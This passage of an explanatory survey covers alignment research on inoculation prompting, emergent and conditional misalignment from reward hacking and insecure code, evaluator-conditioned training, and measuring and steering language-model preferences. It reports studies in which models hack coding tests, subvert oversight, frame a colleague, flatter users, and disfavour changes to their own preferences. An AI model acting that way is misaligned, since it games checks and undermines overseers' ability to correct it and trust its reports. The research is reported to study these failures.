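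Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method in four other settings. They trained models on code that passed only the visible test, restaurant reviews that had high ratings whenever they mentioned ambiance, maths conversations in which the user was always right, and replies to Reddit posts that were persuasive but abusive. Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting, usually with little loss of the skill the data were meant to teach. Unrelated instructions, such as to answer in English, worked much worse.

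The effect can be selective. In the maths conversations, every training answer praised the user and agreed with the user's solution, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that agreed with wrong solutions too. Most instructions to treat the user's solution as correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement. The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective.

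### Why the instruction changes what the model learns

Both groups propose that inoculation works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. As with the agent at the junction, suppose the model gives an answer the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z). The cross-entropy gradient then pushes *z* up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model gives the Spanish version of an answer a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0 and the push is 0.95. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22 and the push to 0.2. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters less surprising, so most of the remaining push is towards writing in capitals.

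Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the outcome. Let T₀ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, T_s how strongly it shows the trait before training when given the instruction, and T* how strongly the training answers show it. If training succeeds in matching the answers, the trait changes by T* − T_s while the instruction is present. Some fraction *k* of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction, so the trained model ends up at

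T = T₀ + k(T* − T_s)

Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for flattery, the untrained model scores 10, and *k* is 0.8.

| Flattery that the instruction elicits before training | Flattery after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|
| 10 (an irrelevant instruction) | 74 |
| 50 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 95 | 6 |

In the last row, the instruction elicits more flattery than the answers contain, so training reduces flattery. The formula also applies to traits the developers want, so the model will learn less of a wanted trait if the instruction happens to elicit it. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained one copy of GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers and another on empathetic, playful ones. The first was asked for brevity during training and learned to be playful but not brief. The second was asked for playfulness and learned neither playfulness nor empathy, presumably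 because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. In these runs *k* was usually close to 1.

The formula predicts that the instructions that best elicit a trait before training will also best inoculate against it. The correlation between elicitation and inoculation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users and for one of the two models trained on code. The other, Qwen 2 base, fits the prediction less well. None of the instructions made it hack the tests before training, yet they still inoculated it. Wichers and colleagues think their method of choosing instructions failed here because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to during fine-tuning, in which case T_s would have changed along the way, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

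### The same reward in reinforcement learning

The models discussed so far imitated fixed answers, but in reinforcement learning a model writes its own, so researchers can hold the reward rule fixed but not the answers. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose tests a program could pass without solving the problem. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit these tests also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. Models trained with a system prompt that described the exploits as acceptable still used them but did not become misaligned in these other ways. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in misalignment at 75 to 90% and report that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

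Jose and Stastny independently replicated the effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, with five runs in each condition, and measured misalignment by averaging ten scores from three evaluations. The evaluations checked, among other things, whether a trading assistant would frame a colleague to get its own role expanded. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned. Models trained with the same reward and a prompt that called hacking acceptable scored very similarly to models that never learned to hack.

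The researchers then tried giving the model the same framing before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this. It described hacking favourably, kept to that view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. After reinforcement learning, though, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary hacking runs.

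Part of this gap may predate the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised misalignment on one evaluation, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded that evaluation. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. In a further test, documents linked hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that later learned to hack adopted those stances, as intended. A reward for passing tests can therefore lead to quite different attitudes, depending on what the model already associates with the behaviour that earns the reward. The developers in this case misjudged those associations even after asking the model about them in several ways.

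Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found less clear results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeated MacDiarmid's experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Nearly all their models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation brought no measurable benefit. One commenter on the post pointed out that an instruction to hack seemed to go with the highest average misalignment, the reverse of Anthropic's result. A reply agreed that misalignment was so rare on most tests, and the error bars so wide, that it was hard to conclude much. The evidence for an effect of framing in reinforcement learning is therefore one company's result and one clear replication, which is less than there is for supervised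 training.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model that behaves well on ordinary questions may still have learned misaligned behavior from its training answers. Dubiński and colleagues again used the data set of insecure code for teaching, this time to fine-tune GPT-4.1. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, as before. The rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because it appears when a prompt contains some cue from the training data.

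Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction had the same weakness. Harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be direct and honest, led them to give misaligned answers that untouched models did not give under the same prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that even "You write secure code" could have this effect.

Other common remedies also fail to remove the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations with 20% insecure code mixed in. The model looked safe on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to fill in a code template. In another experiment, they mixed harmless recipes with poisonous ones that always involved fish. The resulting model gave harmless answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were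 misaligned. Further training on good examples worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

Inoculation does more than hide the same values, because in most conversations a model that is misaligned only when someone mentions a class ranks its options differently from one that is misaligned everywhere. But the finding weakens the explanation that inoculated models have learned less. They seem to have learned some of the trait and tied it to features of the prompt. Tan and colleagues also raise this possibility, and it means that testing a model only on ordinary questions will overstate how much the framing changed the model.

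The cues matter less when training resembles what developers do in practice. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to follow an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated that instruction at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning acts like the instruction, because it also gives a harmless motive for the wrong answer. They did not run full reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown how much conditional misalignment MacDiarmid's inoculated models have.

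### Describing the evaluator

A newer method uses the surrounding text to describe how reliable the feedback is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of its supposed judge. After training, they give the model the label of a better judge than any it has seen and hope it behaves accordingly.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on politically slanted writing, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a label in each prompt naming the slant. They then asked the model for unbiased answers on new topics and measured how evenly it treated requests from opposite sides. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without labels. A third model, trained on the same writing with the same kinds of label but in shuffled pairs, scored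 49.4%. This rules out the possibility that extra words in the prompt were enough, so the first model had to learn from which label went with which answer.

The untrained model scored 82.0%, so labelling the slanted data limited the damage but did not prevent it. The researchers treat the results as directional because the model that graded the answers was related to the one that wrote the training data.

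Their other experiment used reinforcement learning. A model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for calling a wrong answer wrong and *s* points for agreeing with it. The value of *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was fooled. If all values of *s* are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. A model that cannot see *s* therefore gains nothing on average by correcting users instead of agreeing with them, while a model that can see *s* earns more by correcting them when *s* is below 1 and agreeing when *s* is above 1.

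When the researchers told the trained models that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, models trained with accurate labels agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for those trained with shuffled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, of which six learned to use the label and three stayed sycophantic. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept. In both, the improvement appears under a particular label, so it is better evidence that models learn to behave differently for different evaluators than that they acquire a general preference for fairness or accuracy.

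### Was the loss really held fixed?

A defender of structural derivation can object that none of these experiments held the objective fixed. The prompt is part of the data, so changing it changes the empirical loss. Without an instruction, training minimises

L_D(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln p_θ(y_i | x_i)

and with an instruction *s* it minimises

L_D′(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln p_θ(y_i | s, x_i)

The objection is right that these are different functions of θ, even though the answers y_i are the same, so the experiments do not refute the claim that the empirical loss determines a system's values.

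As in the earlier experiments, the loss formula doesn't determine the values, since it was cross-entropy in every supervised run. The trained or rewarded outputs don't determine them either, although people assume they do when they reason that a system must value something because its developers rewarded it for doing that thing. In their Qwen experiments, Tan and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers. The instructions affected the result only as context for those answers, but their wording determined which habit the model learned.

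The change in the empirical loss is also unlikely to explain the difference in values. Neither set of coding conversations contains questions about making money quickly or what the model thinks of women and men. A model that gives vile answers to such questions could have exactly the same loss as one that gives decent answers, on both the insecure code and the teaching version. Neither empirical loss determines which of the two models training will produce. That depends on how a particular model generalises from the data, and there is evidence that models differ. Fine-tuned on the same teaching data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the class-materials note, while GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

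Another experiment by Tan and colleagues kept the prompts as well as the answers fixed. They first taught Qwen to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, all with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the second stage answered in German as Bob too. The empirical loss in the second stage was the same function in both cases, so the outcome depended on what the model had learned earlier. The result can't be attributed to inoculation alone, because the first stage had also taught the model to speak Spanish as Bob, which may itself have protected that habit, but earlier training would be responsible for the difference under either explanation.

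The defender can reply that the earlier training is data too, and that the full data, from pretraining onwards, settle the values. This may be roughly true. The effects of framing usually recurred when researchers changed the random seed, and Tan and colleagues reproduced their main result in other models. But there are exceptions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1, differing only in their seeds, on data that included 90 answers matching facts about Adolf Hitler's life, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, nine of the copies rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. But when told to be funny when roleplaying, some never gave that name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. The seed may have affected the order of the examples, in which case the defender would have to count the order as part of the data.

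## How the values of a trained model are measured

Researchers' conclusions about a model's values depend on how they measure those values. For example, some copies of GPT-4.1 looked very different from each other when tested with a system prompt, but alike when tested without one.

Researchers measure a trained model's values by asking it to choose between options, observing what it does in new situations, and examining or altering its internal activity. The training score isn't enough, because systems with different goals can earn the same score, as the two agents in the corridor did. Testing whether a model's values differ from the goal its loss function was designed to teach requires evidence that could show either result, whatever the score was.

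### Forced choices and the Thurstonian model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked about each pair ten times and varied the order of the options, so the result is the proportion of answers that favored one outcome.

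To turn the proportions into a ranking, they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². On each occasion, the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

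where P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, and a pet parrot has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.36. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances add up to 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.6), and the model picks the kayak about 73% of the time. If both variances were four times as large, the means would still differ by 0.6, but the choices would be noisier. The formula would give Φ(0.3), and the model would pick the kayak about 62% of the time.

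As with the scores for the maze agents, a good fit is evidence that the choices are coherent. It isn't guaranteed, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the fitted model has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Preferences that often go in circles would prevent a good fit. For example, no three means can represent a preference for the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over a horse and the horse over the kayak.

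### What Utility Engineering found

Mazeika's team tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Larger models were more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Cycles became rarer with scale, occurring in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as a consistent maximiser would.

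Coherence is fairly easy to achieve, and even the maze agents had it. The study was controversial because of the content of the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The models' political preferences were closely clustered, and larger models were less favourable to future changes in their own preferences. More reassuringly, larger models more strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

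The ten-to-one figure needs careful reading. The researchers first estimated the utility of saving various numbers of people from each country, and then fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of people saved, the slope a_X is how strongly utility responds to that number, and b_X is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people saved that give equal utility. If both countries have the same slope *a*, the rate is exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a].

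As an invented example, suppose b₁ is larger than b₂ by 0.46 and the variances again add up to 1. When the same number of people would be saved in either country, the model picks the first country about 68% of the time. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6. If *a* is 0.2, the same 68% preference gives an exchange rate of 10. A large ratio can therefore come from a mild preference between countries and little sensitivity to how many people are saved. Both traits would be worth knowing about, but neither is quite what a reader would take "ten lives for one" to mean.

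Other evidence also suggests caution about magnitudes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical judgments that language models made on a person's behalf, such as how much the person would pay for an item. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, exchanging the second for the first should be worth $20 to them. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The judgments concerned somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the coherent rankings in *Utility Engineering*. A model may be much better at ranking options than at stating how far apart they are.

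### Wording, order and forced answers

A question that offers a choice between saving people in one country and saving people in another doesn't state that the people in the rejected option will die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. When one critic reran the released code with options that also stated who would die, the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o appeared to equate with one atheist life fell from about 6 to about 1.4. The researchers replied that they had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies, and that mentioning the deaths describes different states. This defence is reasonable, but it means the answers are poor evidence of how much GPT-4o values the lives themselves.

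Mazeika's team tested whether superficial changes affected the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is compatible with the critic's result, because a correlation ignores scale and would stay at 1 if every difference in utility halved. The outcomes also differ widely, including both kayaks and asteroid strikes, so correlations will tend to be high even if the closer comparisons shift. The broad ranking therefore seems much more robust than the exchange rates.

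The order of the options also affects the answers. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose whichever option came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever came second. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way to express indifference when the question forces a choice, and they found that averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This improvement is a good reason to average but weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging would also help if a habit of answering "A" drowned out a slight preference. The average also doesn't show how stable a preference is when the order changes. The 73% for the kayak could come from a model that chooses it 73% of the time in either position, or from one that chooses it 96% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes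 second.

Forced answers can also hide the lack of any view. A model that finds two outcomes equally good and a model that has no way of comparing them might both choose each outcome with a probability near 50%. Researchers could distinguish them by making one outcome slightly better, which should make the first model prefer it but might not affect the second. Larger models' probabilities are less often near 50%, so this problem matters least for the models with the most coherent preferences.

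### An application to education

The same method works on narrower subjects. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A panel of experts helped draw up 48 principles for AI in education, and 23 experts rated them. Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 choices, all in German.

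GPT-5.1's preferences formed a cycle in only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched its majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. In the top-ranked scenario, an AI adapts automatically to a learner's visual impairment. In the lowest-ranked, it portrays Western culture as superior. GPT-5.1's preferences largely matched the experts' on principles the experts agreed about, such as letting learners discover patterns for themselves.

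Autenrieth also argues that the model takes sides where the experts are divided. On emotional support, 5.9% of the experts favoured an AI that provides it directly, 47.1% favoured one that recognises stress and refers the learner to a person, and the rest thought both had their place. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotional matters in 60% of comparisons, more than for any other topic. But this average includes the scenarios written to contradict each principle. A topic could score highly because its bad scenarios were relatively mild, whereas a scenario that portrays Western culture as superior would lower the average of almost any topic. The 60% is therefore weak evidence that the model favours direct support. The evidence is better on another disputed question, because GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured false balance and favoured separating facts from opinions.

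The study doesn't establish where these preferences came from. Autenrieth suggests that human raters may have rewarded empathetic answers, that the pretraining text may have contained a lot of humanistic writing about education, or that the preferences may emerge with scale. A test of one finished model can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether stated choices predict behaviour

Answering "A" or "B" about a hypothetical outcome is a narrow kind of behaviour, so researchers have looked for the same preferences elsewhere. Mazeika's team asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the answers with separately measured utilities. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences don't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format, though the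 questions were still hypothetical.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which replicated the basic finding that models' preferences are coherent.

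They then gave each model writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and presented them as a competition in which a sponsor would bring about some outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome that the same model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
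|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

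Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that act as incentives or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment strongly supports the claim about incentives but is less informative about behaviour in general, because a conscientious translator might care which charity gets a donation and still translate equally well for either. Developers presumably train assistants to do good work whatever the stakes. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Measured preferences may therefore guide a model's choices and recommendations without affecting how hard it works.

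Games are a closer test of real choice than questionnaires. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final rounds of games, where no later decision could complicate the choice. The most consistent mismatch between predictions and choices concerned the models' own monetary payoffs. Errors about other players' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model. A model's answers alone may therefore be a poor guide to how selfishly it will act.

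Models can also behave differently when they take themselves to be in a test, which is a problem for any measurement based on behaviour.

### Changing a preference from the inside

Internal measurements may help if researchers can show that what they measure affects what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes predicted utilities from the activity produced by reading a single outcome, and were more accurate in larger models. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, the CoinRun critic tracked expected reward while the actor ran through the wall.

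Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, addressed this by altering the activity directly. They had two open models choose which of two tasks to carry out, using a pool of 6,000 tasks that included maths problems, fiction and harmful requests. After fitting utilities to the choices, they trained a probe of the form

û = w · x + b

where *x* is the network's activity after reading a task, û is the predicted utility, and the weights *w* are what the researchers call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In both cases, this was better than a probe based on another network's description of the text, so the topic of a task probably doesn't explain the whole result.

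They then gave Gemma pairs of tasks, and added a small multiple of the vector to its activity on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the sign, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The prompt and the network's parameters were the same throughout, so changing the internal representation was enough to change the choice. This is much better evidence that the representation helps produce the ranking than a correlation would be.

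The vector also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) altered activity in a similar way in Qwen2.5-14B and, according to Gilg and colleagues' summary, found that a single direction controlled judgments of value, sentiment and truth.

The intervention produced no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that their vector is the only one that tracks preferences. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 base represented incentives strongly but that its behaviour reflected them only weakly. Altering the activity of the models in that study changed their choices only weakly and selectively. Finding that a network represents something valuable therefore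 doesn't establish how much that representation influences its behaviour.

It is also unclear whose preferences the vector represents. By default, harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones on Gemma's vector. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher on the same vector. Adding and subtracting the vector still controlled choices under all six characters tested, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of further preferences common to every character. These results fit the persona selection model fairly well. They also mean that a measurement of "the model's values" may describe the values of the Assistant, or of whichever character the prompt has brought out.

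### Coherent, unintended or contrary to training

Discussions of these studies often conflate three findings that each need separate evidence: that a model's preferences are coherent, that nobody intended them, and that they conflict with the training objective.

| Study | Coherent? | Unintended? | In conflict with the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Yes, more so in larger models | Plausible for some preferences | Not tested |
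| Zhou and Ackerman | Yes, in seven newer models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Autenrieth | Yes, in one model on one subject | Left open | Not tested |
| Gilg and colleagues | Enough to predict choices in two models | Not tested | Not tested |

OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted GPT-4o to rank lives by nationality, so calling that preference unintended seems fair. But this is an inference from what a developer would likely want, and it is much weaker for many of the political and educational preferences, since a developer may have hoped for something like them.

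An unintended preference does not necessarily conflict with the training objective. Human raters may have rewarded answers that express it, perhaps without noticing, in which case the model learned what training scored and the objective was misspecified. Or the objective may not have covered the preference, because training never scored any answer that bears on it. To demonstrate a conflict, researchers would have to score the model's preferred answer and an alternative with the rule that trained the model, and find that the alternative scores better. None of these studies does this, and outsiders can't do it for GPT-4o without access to OpenAI's reward models. The CoinRun experiments could show a conflict because the researchers knew that reaching the coin earned the reward and could see the agents run past it.

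*Utility Engineering* reports that as models became more capable, their utilities became more similar, even when different companies had built them. Structural derivation could explain this, since the models were trained with similar losses. But they also learned from overlapping text, which Mazeika and colleagues consider a likely cause. Separating the two explanations would require models trained with the same loss on very different text.

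The same study provides evidence that developers can deliberately change a model's measured preferences through training. The researchers simulated an assembly of American citizens, recorded its votes on pairs of outcomes and fine-tuned a small Llama model to give matching answers. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended answers, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore greatly changed the model's forced choices, but those choices remained a poor guide to its open-ended answers.

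## When training does instil the goal it rewards

Fine-tuning on the votes of a simulated assembly brought a Llama model's choices much closer to that assembly's, so training can move a model's values towards a target. People who think that objectives fix values can build on such results by arguing that enough reinforcement learning makes reward itself a system's goal, or by pointing to cases in which developers tried to give a model some value and largely succeeded.

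### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. An agent trained to put away litter would meet this definition if it preferred pressing its own reward button to tidying up, even if it had no explicit representation of reward.

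Turner reasons that a reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to the rewarded action. When the agent puts a can in the bin, those computations probably recognise litter and steer the arm. The reward does not strengthen computations about the reward button, because they played no part in the action. The agent may later work out that pressing the button would trigger a reward, but its training has not made that a reason to press it. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. Someone who went because the shop was nearby and the company was good becomes more likely to go for those reasons again. The experience reinforces the pursuit of reward only in someone who was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

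Training that selects agents for getting a lot of reward need not favour agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so wanting reward is only one possible result of training, as are seeking the coin and going right in the corridor.

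Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, so an agent trained with one would learn to press the button if that produced the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A capable agent might also deliberately avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would make it care less about litter.

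The argument shows that being trained on reward does not imply wanting reward, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because the outcome depends on what the agent is computing when the reward arrives. Turner limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning how the world responds, and said he had not analysed reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. The text used to pretrain such a model describes rewards, tests and graders, so the model can reason about them early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously.

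### Agents that do pursue reward

Designers can build a system that targets reward directly. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the designers replace the reward model, the system's choices change without further training. Go programs such as AlphaGo similarly search for moves with a high estimated chance of winning.

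Reading the reward function reveals a lot about what these systems pursue, but only because the designers built it, or an estimate of it, into the running system. The same inference doesn't extend to a policy that runs without either. Planning systems also usually rely on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong, as the critic's was in CoinRun.

A policy can also learn to follow reward without containing the reward function, which is called meta-learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one pays out. REINFORCE can train a simple network with no memory to pull the left lever every time. If the payout then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until more training changes its parameters. But if the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the payout often switches levers during training,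 REINFORCE can produce a network that changes levers after a run of failures, even when its parameters are frozen.

For example, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped. Ignoring further swaps, three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, a probability of 39%. A fourth raises them to 256:99, or 72%. A network that had learned the best strategy would keep pulling the same lever through three failures and switch after the fourth.

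Meta-learning is a good objection to any claim that policy-gradient methods can't produce reward-directed behaviour. It doesn't support structural derivation, because REINFORCE produced both networks from the same payout rule. The second network differed in its memory, its access to past rewards and the swaps during its training. It is also unclear whether the second network wants reward in Turner's sense or uses it as evidence of which lever works, because the task gives no way to tell.

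### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

Language models now train on many kinds of task, and this may matter more than the choice of algorithm. A model could learn separate tricks for fixing code, solving equations and writing summaries. It could also learn a general habit of working out what the grader is checking for. Training could reinforce that habit in every kind of task, whereas it reinforces each trick in only one. Turner himself raised this possibility.

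A toy model from 2026 puts the argument into equations. It divides a language model's answers in each environment into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let *p* be the share of reward-seeking answers, *a* their average reward, and *b* the average reward of the other answers, called the local skill. The expected reward is

R = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Each of *p*, *a* and *b* depends on a hidden number through the same S-shaped function that gave the agent at the junction its probability of going right. If training follows the gradient of R, the push on the number behind *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), and the push on the number behind *b* is (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*). A separate learnability factor can strengthen or weaken each push. Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while it earns more than the alternative, and it grows slowly while it is rare.

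Suppose 1% of answers are reward-seeking at the start, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3. The push on the habit of thinking about the grader is about 0.003, and the push on the local skill is about 0.21, 70 times as large. In a single environment, the model therefore gets good at the task long before it starts thinking much about the grader. Once *b* passes 0.6, thinking about the grader is a disadvantage.

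The result changes if there are many environments and the habit transfers completely between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The pushes on the habit then add up. We can keep the arithmetic simple by holding *a* at 0.6, making the learnabilities equal, and assuming that every environment starts the same and gets as much training as the single one did.

| Number of environments | Share of reward-seeking answers when local skill reaches 0.6 |
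|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 125 | 52% |
| 150 | Nearly 100% |

With 150 environments, the habit becomes so common that the model produces hardly any other answers to learn from, and its local skill almost stops improving. The threshold is sharp because the habit grows faster as it becomes more common.

In the original model, *a* can also improve with training. The simulations use up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity. Reward-seeking still becomes more common as environments are added, if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

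These conditions may not hold in practice. A model that correctly guesses what a grader checks may still need local skill to provide it, but the equations treat the two skills as independent. They also treat reward-seeking as a single quantity and add up transfers between environments. Arithmetic and careful reasoning also help in many environments, so varied training could strengthen them without making the model think about graders. Researchers could test the equations by training small language models in which they can measure the initial advantage and the transfer, but until then the numbers are only illustrations.

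Even if the equations are roughly right, a system's values don't depend only on its reward rule. They also depend on the starting share of reward-seeking answers, which comes largely from pretraining, and on the number of environments, which the developers choose. With the same kind of reward in each environment, reward-seeking stays rare with 100 environments and takes over with 150.

### Cheating and its motives

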